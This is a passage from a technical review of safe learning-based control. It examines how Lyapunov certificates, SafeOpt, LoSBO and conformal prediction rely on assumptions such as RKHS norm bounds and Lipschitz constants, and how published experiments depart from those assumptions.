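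Cirrincione and Fagiolini's controller also passes each torque through a safety filter, which replaces it with the nearest torque that makes V fall fast enough. In states where the motors have no influence on V, no such torque exists unless V falls fast enough by itself. They propose to certify this condition empirically, although they write when explaining their design that "empirically-verified feasibility is not sufficient in a safety-critical context".

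### When the experiment uses a different number from the proof

The theorems in the three papers on expected costs assume a known bound on the RKHS norm, but the papers' experiments depart from the theory in other ways too.

Vignola and colleagues draw M random models from a Gaussian process and require the policy to respect the cost limit in every one of them. This is enough for safety if at least one sampled model is close to the true dynamics and the limit includes a margin for the remaining difference. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, their theory requires

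M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−q·(B²/2 + φ)))

where q is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the norm, and φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For q = 2, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, M has to be more than 24,000 even if φ is left out. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, they set M to 30 to match the computing cost of an earlier method. By the formula, 30 samples are enough for 95% confidence only if B is below about 1.5, again without φ.

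Vignola and colleagues say that the number of samples required in theory can be large, and that far fewer sufficed in practice. Their main experiments also use a faster sampling method that their theory does not cover. They compared it with the method they analysed, and neither produced a violation on the pendulum or the cart-pole. For a physical model race car, they replaced the Gaussian process (GP) with five neural networks, and state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

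The method of Wendl and colleagues switches to a cautious backup policy whenever the predicted cost gets too high. The prediction includes a penalty for model uncertainty, and the theorem prescribes its weight:

C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √q)·β/σ

Here γ is the discount factor, not the information measure from the formula for β. C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, q = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. If the model's uncertainty is 0.01 at every step, the penalties add up to about 5,900 over a run, while the real costs cannot exceed 100. Under any limit below 100, the method would always use the backup policy.

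In their experiments, they estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks and test different weights for the penalty. They report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable and that larger weights made safety on the cart-pole more consistent.

As and colleagues concede that the algorithm they analyse is difficult to implement, and they use it as a guide for a practical one. Their proof requires the true dynamics to belong to a set of plausible models. In the camera-based version, this set consists of a few neural networks, and the true dynamics are almost certainly not among them. Safety then depends on a new assumption, that the networks' predictions differ enough to cover the real error. This version also lacks the safe starting policies that the theorem assumes. Instead, it first collects 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of its total, without a safety requirement.

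### What surveys say and what a count would need

The survey by Brunke and colleagues lists verifying modelling assumptions among the open problems of safe learning in robotics. It gives known Lipschitz constants as an example of an assumption that is hard to confirm before a robot starts to operate. Vignola and colleagues write that earlier methods for constrained problems replaced an intractable worst-case calculation with heuristics, "sacrificing the original theoretical guarantees".

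These are expert judgements, and none of these authors offers or cites a systematic count. A useful count would have to treat each premise separately. For example, the pendulum experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues would count as verified for the Lyapunov function and the policy but unverified for β and the dynamics, so a single yes or no for the whole paper would be misleading. The count would also have to separate methods that need an error bound from those, like Chow's, that do not.

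### The case for unverified assumptions

Papers usually defend their assumptions by saying that no theorem is possible without them. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that safe learning of this kind is impossible without assumptions, and As and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. They are right, because samples alone cannot rule out a narrow bump between them. But the need for an assumption does not justify the particular number used in an experiment.

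Another defence is that the heuristics work. Fiedler and colleagues grant that a fixed β can be useful in practice and cite successful applications by others. Experiments also suggest that accounting for model uncertainty, as the proofs do, helps even when their numbers do not apply. On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, As and colleagues compared their method with a version that ignored model uncertainty, and only that version broke the safety limits. Vignola and colleagues likewise saw violations only when they enforced the limit on the average model instead of on all 30 sampled models.

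Results like these cannot replace the guarantee, because they come from too few runs. Vignola and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds. If five runs produce no violations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing by experiment alone that at most 5% of runs fail would take 59 runs without a failure at the same confidence level, and the result would apply only to the system tested.

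How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. For robots that can survive a few crashes, Fiedler and colleagues recommend other algorithms that tolerate them. SafeOpt is intended for cases where even one failure is unacceptable, such as medical treatments that could harm a patient. In those cases, nobody can tune β by trial and error, because β is supposed to make the trials safe. Fiedler and colleagues also found in simulations that β = 2 can lead to unsafe experiments.

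### Checklists

In the same paper, Fiedler and colleagues propose that every assumption should be reasonable and that users should be able to verify it. In their view, a known bound on the RKHS norm fails this standard.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper states all the assumptions behind each theoretical result. In the checklist's guidelines, it also asks them to discuss how the assumptions might fail in practice. Authors can do both without testing anything. A stricter checklist would require them to report the value of each constant in the experiments, where it came from, and whether it satisfies the theorem. Vignola and colleagues already provide part of this by reporting how many models they sampled, why they chose that number, and which versions of their method the theory does not cover.

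## Simulations in which the assumptions are deliberately broken

A β that is too small for the theorem might still be large enough in practice. To test this, Fiedler and colleagues built functions whose RKHS norm and Lipschitz constant they knew, ran SafeOpt with one assumption violated and the others satisfied, and counted the failures.

### How often the error bound fails

The first experiment tested the error bound without any optimisation. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval [0, 1], each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level to each data set, then checked whether the function stayed within β·σ of the mean, with β = 2, at every point on a fine grid.

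The bound was tested on 10,000 data sets for each function. It failed on an average of 2,727 of them, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The largest standard deviation possible with this average is about 4,450, which would occur only if the bound always failed for some functions and never for the others. The observed standard deviation is 87% of that maximum, so for most functions the bound must have failed either very rarely or nearly every time.

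An engineer has only one machine, and therefore one function. If that function is a bad one, collecting a new data set will not help, and success on other machines is weak evidence about this one. Knowing the norm would not identify the bad functions either, since all 100 had the same norm. A valid β would have covered them all, but for a norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, such a β is at least 13 even before the first measurement.

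The width of the checked interval is uncertain. In the paper's preprint, Fiedler and colleagues give the interval as −2 to 2, with data only between 0 and 1, and report the same counts. If they did check the wider interval, many failures may have occurred far from any data, where β = 2 allows for values up to about 2 but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

### From failed bounds to unsafe experiments

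A failed bound leads to an unsafe experiment only if SafeOpt tries a setting where the function is below both the bound's lower limit and the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself, setting the threshold slightly below each function's average so that a good part of the interval was unsafe.

In the simulations, SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant was the steepest slope of the true function, measured on a fine grid, plus 10%. A user could not calculate this for an unknown function. The kernel and noise level were also correct, so the failures were clearly due to β, the only wrong value. A user who also has to guess the other values could do worse.

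On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 included an unsafe experiment. Fiedler and colleagues then tried Real-β-SafeOpt, the same algorithm with β calculated from the determinant formula. With the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe. When they understated the norm as 2.5, 1,338 were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100. If the noise was the same as in the runs with β = 2, β was still at least 5.5 in the runs with the understated norm, more than the constants of 2 to 4 in published implementations.

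Fiedler and colleagues selected this function because it showed many violations. They defend the choice on the grounds that the guarantee has to hold for every function, and chance cannot explain the result. A function with a true failure rate of 1% would produce about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000, and very rarely more than 130. But 2,862 is not a typical count, as the results for all 100 functions show:

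| Algorithm and setting | Runs not started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm understated as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm overstated as 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
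| LoSBO (described below) | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is 100% if a run identifies the best setting and 0% if its choice only just meets the safety threshold.

When the norm is understated by a factor of four, the average failure rate is 0.859%, below the permitted 1%. The average alone would make this error look harmless.

With the valid β, no runs were unsafe, but many never started. This happened in nearly a third of the runs with the correct norm, presumably because no new setting counted as safe, and in more than two thirds when the norm was doubled. The theorem permits 10,000 unsafe runs in a million, so the valid β was probably larger than these functions required.

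Fiedler and colleagues also tested Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm but the wrong length scale, the distance over which the function is expected to vary. They used the rougher Matérn kernel and made its length scale four times too long. They report unsafe experiments in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but both are far above 1%. The wrong length scale also makes the stated norm wrong. Quadrupling this kernel's length scale can multiply a function's norm by up to eight, so a function with a norm of 10 under the correct kernel may have a norm of nearly 80 under the one used.

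### LoSBO: a safe set without the norm

Real-β-SafeOpt still needs a bound on the norm, which engineers have no way to supply. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which judges safety from a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring a score y at setting x, it adds to the safe set every setting x′ with

y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

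where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true score at x is at least y − E, because the noise never exceeds E. The score at x′ can be lower than that by at most L·‖x − x′‖, so it is at least h. If the starting settings are safe, every later one is safe too.

For example, with y = 0.8, E = 0.05, h = 0.5 and L = 2, every setting within 0.125 of x joins the safe set.

The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next, but it no longer affects which settings count as safe. A wrong kernel or β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so users may adjust β even during a run. The guarantee also holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

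In practice, Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E of twice the noise limit. Otherwise, a safe setting with a true score of 0.505 could produce a measurement of 0.495 and trigger an emergency stop.

LoSBO reached a final performance of 90.90% with β = 2, against 82.45% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. It also did better on functions from the rougher kernel and when the length scale was wrong. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the small β, which makes the search less conservative. However, LoSBO has no guarantee that it will explore everything it safely could, because SafeOpt's proof of this does not carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, although they never saw this happen.

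### When LoSBO's own constants are wrong

All these LoSBO runs used a Lipschitz constant taken from the true function. Fiedler and colleagues report no runs in which they understated it, so their zero failures only confirm what the proof already guarantees when its assumptions hold.

If the assumed constant is too small, the rule can allow unsafe points. If the real constant in the example above is 4 instead of 2, the true score may be 0.75 at x and 0.25 at a distance of 0.125, which is below the threshold of 0.5. In general, the score can fall below the threshold by up to the error in the constant multiplied by the distance. The danger is greatest after a high score, because the rule then allows the longest step. The original SafeOpt has the same weakness. LoSBO removes one of SafeOpt's doubtful assumptions but still relies on the assumed constant.

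The noise can also exceed its assumed limit, E. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and E is 0.2, about one measurement in 44 is too high by more than E. Over 20 measurements, there is a 37% chance of at least one such error. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) avoids a hard noise limit by averaging nearby measurements, which gives a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant.

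*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints and uses it to tune a simulated car's steering controller. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its path, and its rate of turn had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after an artificial disturbance. A controller setting counts as safe only if it passes LoSBO's test for each constraint. The printed rule applies the latest score to every setting in the safe set instead of only to the one that produced it. This would be unsafe, but the proof uses the correct version.

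Menn and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of points and expert knowledge. For the constraint on turning, they used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on a real car, where they relied on expert judgement and what they had learned from the simulations. They did not vary the constants to find out when safety would fail. In 100 simulated runs per configuration, neither their algorithm nor a multi-constraint version of SafeOpt violated a constraint, so these simulations cannot show which safety rule is more reliable.

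### From one-dimensional functions to control

One function on which 2,862 runs were unsafe is enough to refute the claim that β = 2 is safe whenever the other settings are correct. These experiments cannot show how often β = 2 fails on real machines.

The failure rates depend on the norm the experimenters chose and on how they generated the functions. Fiedler and colleagues set the norm to 10, and functions with a smaller norm would break a bound with β = 2 less often. For the counts above, they combined functions from a fixed mathematical basis. They note that such combinations look bumpier than sums of kernels and seem to be harder for the error bounds to cover.

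Random functions of this type are also about equally bumpy everywhere, whereas a controller's performance score can collapse suddenly near instability.

The number of settings also matters. With one setting, the kernel's length scale was about 0.14, so the interval from 0 to 1 was only about seven length scales long and 20 experiments could cover it well. With six settings, there would be 7⁶, or about 118,000, regions one length scale wide, and safety in nearly all of them would depend on the assumptions alone.

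Tokmak and colleagues tested SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a four-legged robot. They trained a policy for each task, changed the simulator, for example by adding wind, and then used SafeOpt to tune a constant correction to the policy's actions. With a small assumed norm, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit, and the simulated lunar lander crashed. With a large assumed norm, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. In the two tasks with six and eight settings to tune, it hardly explored even with the small norm, because the grid was too coarse.

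These tasks have realistic scores, but nobody knows their true norms. The failures are the evidence that the small value was too small, and there is no way to tell by what factor.

For learned dynamics, the first experiment of Fiedler and colleagues is more relevant than their SafeOpt runs, because it tests only whether a Gaussian process's error bound covers an unknown function, such as the change in one state variable over one time step. The count of 2,862 unsafe runs also depends on how SafeOpt chooses experiments and has no direct counterpart in a Lyapunov proof.

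### Misstated bounds in Lyapunov certificates

Two papers come close to testing controllers with a Lyapunov proof under deliberately broken assumptions. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) includes simulations of how badly chosen kernel parameters affect the error bound, and demonstrates a tracking controller on a simulated robot arm. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) treats the kernel parameters as unknown and gives each a range of possible values, including in a control experiment. Both papers concern errors in the kernel parameters rather than an understated β or an understated Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics.

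Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment, which used a β of 2, cannot replace such a test. Fiedler and colleagues' results vary so much between functions that testing one may tell us little about others.

Failure rates from SafeOpt would not carry over to certificates, because a certificate has other safety margins. In the worked example with the model 0.5x and a stated error bound of 0.1, the grid test certified a decrease for |x| between 0.4 and 1. Suppose the real system is x′ = 0.5x + e:

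| True error e | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | V still falls throughout the certified region |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | V fails to fall at some certified states, but the state stays between −1 and 1 |
| Above 0.5 | The state can leave the interval |

In this example, the error can be almost twice the stated bound before the certificate becomes false, and five times the bound before the system leaves the interval. A finer grid would remove some of this margin because it would certify states closer to the goal, where a smaller error can stop the Lyapunov function from decreasing. An experiment with misstated bounds would therefore need to count false certificates separately from departures from the interval, and repeat both counts for several grid spacings.

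## Measuring model error on held-out data and during operation

Fiedler and colleagues could count failures because they had generated the unknown functions themselves. The designer of a real controller doesn't know the true dynamics, but can compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, either on recorded data kept out of training or while the machine is running.

### A check on simulated traffic signals

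Chandra and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving its assumptions unverified, and they made such a comparison for their own method. Their program controls the signals at 16 intersections in a 4×4 grid in the traffic simulator SUMO. It should keep the average queue to at most 50 vehicles, the longest wait to at most 120 seconds, and throughput to at least 80% of a baseline. The violation d is the total amount by which a state breaks these limits. The world model averages the predictions of five neural networks. An action passes the safety test if the model predicts that it will change the Lyapunov function V by at most −κ·d + δ, where κ sets the required rate of decrease and δ is a small slack.

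The check compares a measured error with a threshold. For each held-out transition, the program divides the distance between the predicted and the actual next state by the size of the actual one plus 0.1, which avoids dividing by almost zero. The average of these relative errors was 0.074, give or take 0.008. The threshold is

ε* = (δ + κ·d̄) / (L·(1 + J))

where d̄ is the average violation under the learned policy. L = 2.41 and J = 1.23 are the limits that the authors derive from spectral normalisation for the Lyapunov function and the world model. The threshold came to 0.089. Because 0.074 is smaller, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the conditions of their theorem hold, and that the expected violation eventually stays at or below δ/κ.

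Over ten random seeds, 95.2% of episodes had no violation. The figure was 69% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety constraint, and 86% for LAMBDA, an earlier safe method that also learns a model. V fell on 92.3% of steps.

### An average in place of a worst case

The decrease condition requires a bound on the model error at every state, but the proof uses the average error of 0.074 as that bound. Errors at individual states can be much larger than the average, and here they could occur in the congested states, where the safety test matters most.

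The argument still fails when averaged over states, because relative errors may be larger at larger states. Suppose half the states have size 0.5 and a relative error of 0.02, and the other half have size 1.5 and a relative error of 0.128. The average relative error is again 0.074 and the average size is 1, but the average absolute error is 0.101, which is more than the product of those two averages.

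A mean error can still support a weaker theorem. If every action passes the safety test under the model, V changes by at most −κ·d + δ + L·e at each step, where e is the absolute error. V cannot go below zero, so adding up these changes over a long run limits the average violation to

(δ + L·ē) / κ

where ē is the average absolute error along the run. With δ = 0.05, κ = 0.5 and ē = 0.1, the limit is 0.58. The printed theorem gives δ/κ, or 0.1, as if model error had no effect once it was below the threshold.

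This weaker version also requires every action to pass the test, but the published algorithm adjusts a failing action by a fixed number of gradient steps and then uses it without retesting it.

### Problems with the threshold

The Lyapunov argument needs an absolute error, so the proof converts the relative one by assuming that the next state is at most 1 + J times as large as the current one. J should describe how strongly the true dynamics respond to a change of state. Chandra and colleagues can't access the true dynamics, so they use the world model's limit of 1.23 as a proxy for J. If the true value of J is above about 1.68, the threshold drops below 0.074 and the check fails. Traffic can change abruptly, for example when a queue grows back into the previous intersection and blocks it.

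The conversion also depends on the size of the current state. The appendix divides the threshold by the mean norm of the state, but the main text omits this division and reports 0.089. The check fails if the mean norm exceeds about 1.2. The state includes queues, waiting times, forecasts and their uncertainties, the time of day, and the day of the week. In the usual encoding, with a sine and a cosine for each, the two time variables alone have a norm of 1.41. Measuring the absolute error directly would make both the proxy and the division unnecessary.

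The threshold for model error gives the slack δ the wrong sign. The safety test lets V change by at most −κ·d + δ under the model, so V is sure to fall only if model error adds less than κ·d − δ, but the threshold uses κ·d̄ + δ. The reported figures imply κ·d̄ + δ is about 0.48. With the sign corrected, the measured error passes only if δ is below about 0.04.

The average violation is in the numerator, so the threshold loosens as the policy gets worse. If δ is 0.1, doubling the average violation raises the threshold from 0.089 to 0.159. For a policy that never breaks a limit, the threshold would be 0.019, and the same world model would fail the check. To account for this dependence on the policy, Chandra and colleagues start with an assumed violation of 1.0, measure the real one after training, recompute the threshold, and retrain with tighter constraints if the check fails. The recomputed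 threshold reflects the measured violation, but it is still looser for policies with larger average violations.

The margin is thin even as printed. The proof divides the error by the size of the next state without adding 0.1, and the error measured that way is 0.082.

### What the traffic experiment supports

The check is more informative than a statement that the model error is small, because it could have failed and anyone can use the published formula and constants to work out which changes would make it fail.

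The safety results do not depend on the theorem. Removing the Lyapunov constraint reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 95.2% to 71.4%, while the reward rose slightly. Using the constraint only as a penalty gave 85.3% with a small weight and 91.2% with a larger one. This is good evidence that the constraint makes the controller safer in this simulator.

V decreased on 92.3% of steps, which is harder to interpret. If V has the same value at the start and end of an episode, its rises and falls must cancel, so the average rise on the remaining 7.7% of steps is 12 times the average fall. A certificate as Berkenkamp and colleagues define it would allow no rises outside a small set around the goal.

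### Conformal prediction

Chandra and colleagues bound the error of their traffic forecasts with conformal prediction, a better-founded method, and the bounds covered 91.4% of outcomes against a target of 90%. They do not use it to bound the world model's error in the Lyapunov check.

Conformal prediction replaces the average error with a high-ranking one. Take n errors, one from each of n independent test runs, and sort them from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

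k = (1 − α)·(n + 1), rounded up

Suppose an engineer starts the pendulum 19 times from random states and records one prediction error from each run. For α = 0.1, k is 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error. If the two largest errors are 0.004 and 0.05 radians, the bound is 0.004 radians. The error in a twentieth run is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18.

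The argument requires no Lipschitz constant, no RKHS norm and no assumption about the shape of the errors. It works for any model, though a bad model gets a large bound. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs at least 99 runs. With fewer, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite bound.

The argument requires the 20 errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Errors from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but errors from successive steps of one run generally are not, because the pendulum's state and the model's error are both similar from one step to the next. A thousand transitions from one run may therefore contain much less information than a thousand separate runs.

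Conformal prediction is consistent with the earlier result that samples cannot rule out a narrow bump, because it allows bumps that new runs rarely encounter. Its 90% coverage is an average over all the situations that can arise. If the pendulum spends 90% of its time near upright and 10% near 25 degrees, a 90% bound may always hold near upright and always fail near 25 degrees. A Lyapunov certificate for the whole region requires the bound to hold in both places.

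The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 19 runs can give a bound that is much too low. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk with a stricter rule. It reduces α by √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)) before choosing the rank, which gives 95% confidence that the calibration set's bound has at least 90% coverage. The rule needs at least 150 runs, and with 1,000 runs it sets the bound at the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

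### From one prediction to a whole run

A controller relies on the error bound at every step, so small risks add up. If the bound fails with a probability of 1% at each step, independently, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 63%. Even if failures are not independent, the risk over a run never exceeds the sum of the per-step risks. To keep the total to at most 10% over 200 steps, an engineer could therefore allow 0.05% per step, which would take at least 1,999 calibration runs.

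A more efficient method is to record only the largest error in each run and apply the quantile rule to those maxima. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for a related quantity, the error in estimating the current state from sensor data. With probability 1 − α, the resulting bound holds simultaneously at all sampling times of a new run. The errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run counts as a single sample. The method requires calibration runs in which the true state is known, and the new run must come from the same controlled system.

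When planning several steps ahead, errors carry over because each prediction starts from the previous one. The gap between the true and predicted states comes from the model's error in the latest step and from the earlier gap after it has passed through the model. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1.1 and its error in each step is at most 0.01, the gap after ten steps is at most 0.16. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this recursion and points out that it needs a Lipschitz constant only for the predictor, which the designer can enforce.

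### When the new bound changes the policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues put a conformal bound into a Lyapunov controller. In continuous time, their controller chooses an action for which the predicted rate of change of V is at most

−c·V − r·‖∇V‖

where c is the required rate of decrease, r is the error bound and ‖∇V‖ is the slope of V. The last term covers the worst effect that an error of size r can have on V. The decrease then holds along every run on which the error stays below r, even if the model is much worse in places that the run never visits. The guarantee covers only a fixed length of time and a random starting state, so it is weaker than a region of attraction.

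The runs used to compute r followed an old policy. A controller that uses r takes different actions, visits different states and makes different errors, so the new run is not exchangeable with the old ones.

In their example of how this can fail, a single state variable x must not go below zero. The model is ẋ = u, but the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)·u, so an action that raises x in the model lowers it in the true system. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which raises x in the true system and keeps every calibration run safe. For two-second runs starting between 0 and 1, the 90% error bound is about 1.34. To keep x well above zero, a controller with this bound and a barrier constraint applies a positive u of at least 0.84. This lowers x and pushes the error above 1.34 in every run, and the new runs all become unsafe with probability 1.

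The example shows that a calibrated bound does not always hold with its stated probability once the controller starts using it. The example is extreme, because its model gets the direction of the control wrong, and most learned models are better.

As a remedy, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the policy in episodes and add a margin for the change. If q is the conformal bound measured under the present policy, the next policy must use a bound r with

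r ≥ q + B·(largest difference between the two policies' actions)

The factor B limits how much the largest model error in a run can grow when the policy changes. Suppose the current bound is 1.0, the measured q is 0.6, and changing the bound can change the error by at most a quarter as much. The next bound is then 0.68, because 0.6 + 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.68) = 0.68. The engineer measures the errors again under the new policy and repeats the step.

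Computing B requires Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the model and the policy. Conformal prediction avoids the need for the true dynamics' constant while the policy is fixed, but computing B for a changed policy requires it again. B also grows exponentially with the length of the run. If neighbouring trajectories can separate at an exponential rate of 2 per second, the growth factor is about 7 over one second and 22,000 over five. The paper suggests estimating B from data instead, but, as with any Lipschitz constant, ensuring that the estimate is reliably high enough requires further assumptions.

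Near the goal, the Lyapunov condition can also conflict with the stability theorem's assumption that the policy is continuous. For the model ẋ = u and V = x², the condition requires u to be at most −r just to the right of zero and at least r just to the left, so the policy has to jump at zero. Exempting a small set around the goal, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do, would avoid the conflict but give weaker convergence. The barrier version of the theorem does not have this problem.

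*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits policy change differently, by starting from a policy known to be safe and capping the density ratio, which is an outcome's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. If the ratio for complete runs is at most 2, a failure with a 1% probability under the safe policy has at most a 2% probability under the new one. Capping the ratio for each action would be much weaker, since a ratio of 1.05 per action can grow to about 130 over 100 actions.

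### A quadrotor in the wind

Conditions can also change while the policy stays the same, for example when wind starts to blow. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the present situation, often the most recent data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) explains that, for learned dynamics, coverage can still fall short of its nominal level by up to a weighted average of the distances between the old and new error distributions. If that average is 0.05, a nominal 90% may be only 85%. The distances are usually unknown, so an engineer has to assume a limit on the shortfall too.

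*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted conformal prediction to keep a 38-gram quadrotor away from obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network learns the unmodelled acceleration during the flight, and a barrier constraint allows for the remaining error. The paper states the conformal guarantee without the shortfall in coverage.

Nobody can measure the true unmodelled acceleration directly, so they offer two ways to bound the network's error. One calculates the acceleration from the difference between successive measured states, which is an approximation. The other avoids the approximation and gives the bound

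(L₁·ℓ₁ + L₂·ℓ₂)/2 + (L₂ + 2)·q

Here q is the conformal bound on the error in the predicted state, L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned disturbance, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limit how fast the true and predicted states move. Spectral normalisation can limit L₂ but not L₁, which depends on the wind and the machine.

The formula also does not match how q is collected. The proof requires prediction errors over a full unit of time, but the errors in the calibration data cover one sampling interval, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. If the network's model omits a constant acceleration of 1 m/s², its velocity prediction is off by 0.01 m/s after one interval. Both disturbances are constant in this case, so L₁ and L₂ are zero, and the formula bounds the omitted acceleration at 0.02 m/s² when it is actually 1 m/s².

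In simulation, Pan and colleagues knew the true disturbance and could check how often their bounds covered it. They aimed for only 60% coverage because a higher target made the controller too cautious at the start. With the approximate method and online learning, coverage was between 57% and 67% across six settings, and fell below the target in three of them. The method with Lipschitz constants covered the true disturbance more often, but kept the robot much further from obstacles. In one setting with a changing disturbance, the average distance was 2.62 metres, compared with 0.36 metres for the approximate method. The robot hit no obstacles with either method in ten trials per setting. Since the approximate bound failed to cover the disturbance about 40% of the time, other safety margins must have helped prevent collisions.

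The real flights used the approximate method with a target of 90%. The quadrotor had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle, and the four versions of the controller broke this limit between 0.38% and 1.43% of the time. Two earlier adaptive controllers broke it about 53% of the time. A cautious robust controller broke it 0.06% of the time, but it kept a larger distance. The flights therefore show a large improvement over the earlier adaptive controllers, but they do not support the abstract's statement that the approach "guarantees safety at all time", and they did not test the bound that uses Lipschitz constants.

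### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted failure rate after each observation:

next αₜ = αₜ + s·(α − missₜ)

where s is a step size and missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.005. One miss in ten keeps αₜ steady. Over a long period the share of misses therefore approaches 10%, whatever process produces the data. The step size still matters over a shorter period. In the traffic forecasts of Chandra and colleagues, coverage was 91.4% with a step size of 0.05 but only 87.8% with 0.2.

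Long-run coverage is a weak basis for safety because the theorem does not limit the probability that the error exceeds its bound at any particular moment, and a single miss can crash a machine. A useless method that gives an infinitely wide bound nine times out of ten and a bound of zero the tenth time also has 90% coverage.

Some control papers treat the long-run rate in Gibbs and Candès's result as a probability that holds at each step. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in its theorem for a barrier constraint with an adaptive margin, so the theorem does not follow from that result.

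Their design has the clear advantage, though, of using no Lipschitz constant. It measures the error in the barrier condition directly, by comparing the predicted value with the value that occurs, so it doesn't have to convert an error in the predicted state into an error in the condition. A Lyapunov method could likewise record the error in the predicted change of V. This would remove L_v from the test at the states measured, but the method would still have to account for the states in between.

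With a failure target of 2%, all 100 simulated cart-pole runs and 98 of 100 quadrotor runs were safe. Without the adaptive margin, only 19 cart-pole runs and no quadrotor runs were safe. Even with the margin, at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% for the cart-pole and 6% for the quadrotor, both above the target.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) counts an action as safe only if the predicted safety margin is larger than 2·L·Γ, where Γ is the adaptive error bound and L is the Lipschitz constant of the function that measures the margin. With L = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the predicted margin has to exceed 0.2. The paper states explicitly that its guarantee assumes the adaptive procedure keeps the actual failure rate close to its target over time. The designer chooses the margin function and can therefore find its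 Lipschitz constant, but checking the failure rate requires data from the running system.

### Watching the error bound in flight

A controller can also use new measurements to determine when to stop relying on its model. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a monitor that does this for a quadrotor learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground.

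The method uses reachability analysis instead of a Lyapunov function. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance, the part of the dynamics missing from the known equations, and gives a range for it at each state. The program uses these ranges to compute a safe set and a safe controller that should keep the vehicle inside it. The learning program may choose any action while the vehicle is in the interior of the set, and the safe controller takes over at the edge.

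This computation can take seconds or minutes, and the ranges may turn out to be wrong in the meantime. Between updates, the monitor uses each new measurement to recalculate the probability that the disturbance lies within the range used for the safe set. Suppose that range was ±0.196, and the estimate is now 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that the disturbance is in the range is then about 82%. If the minimum is 90%, the safe controller takes over at once, even if the system is in the middle of the safe set. The learning program gets control back when the probability recovers.

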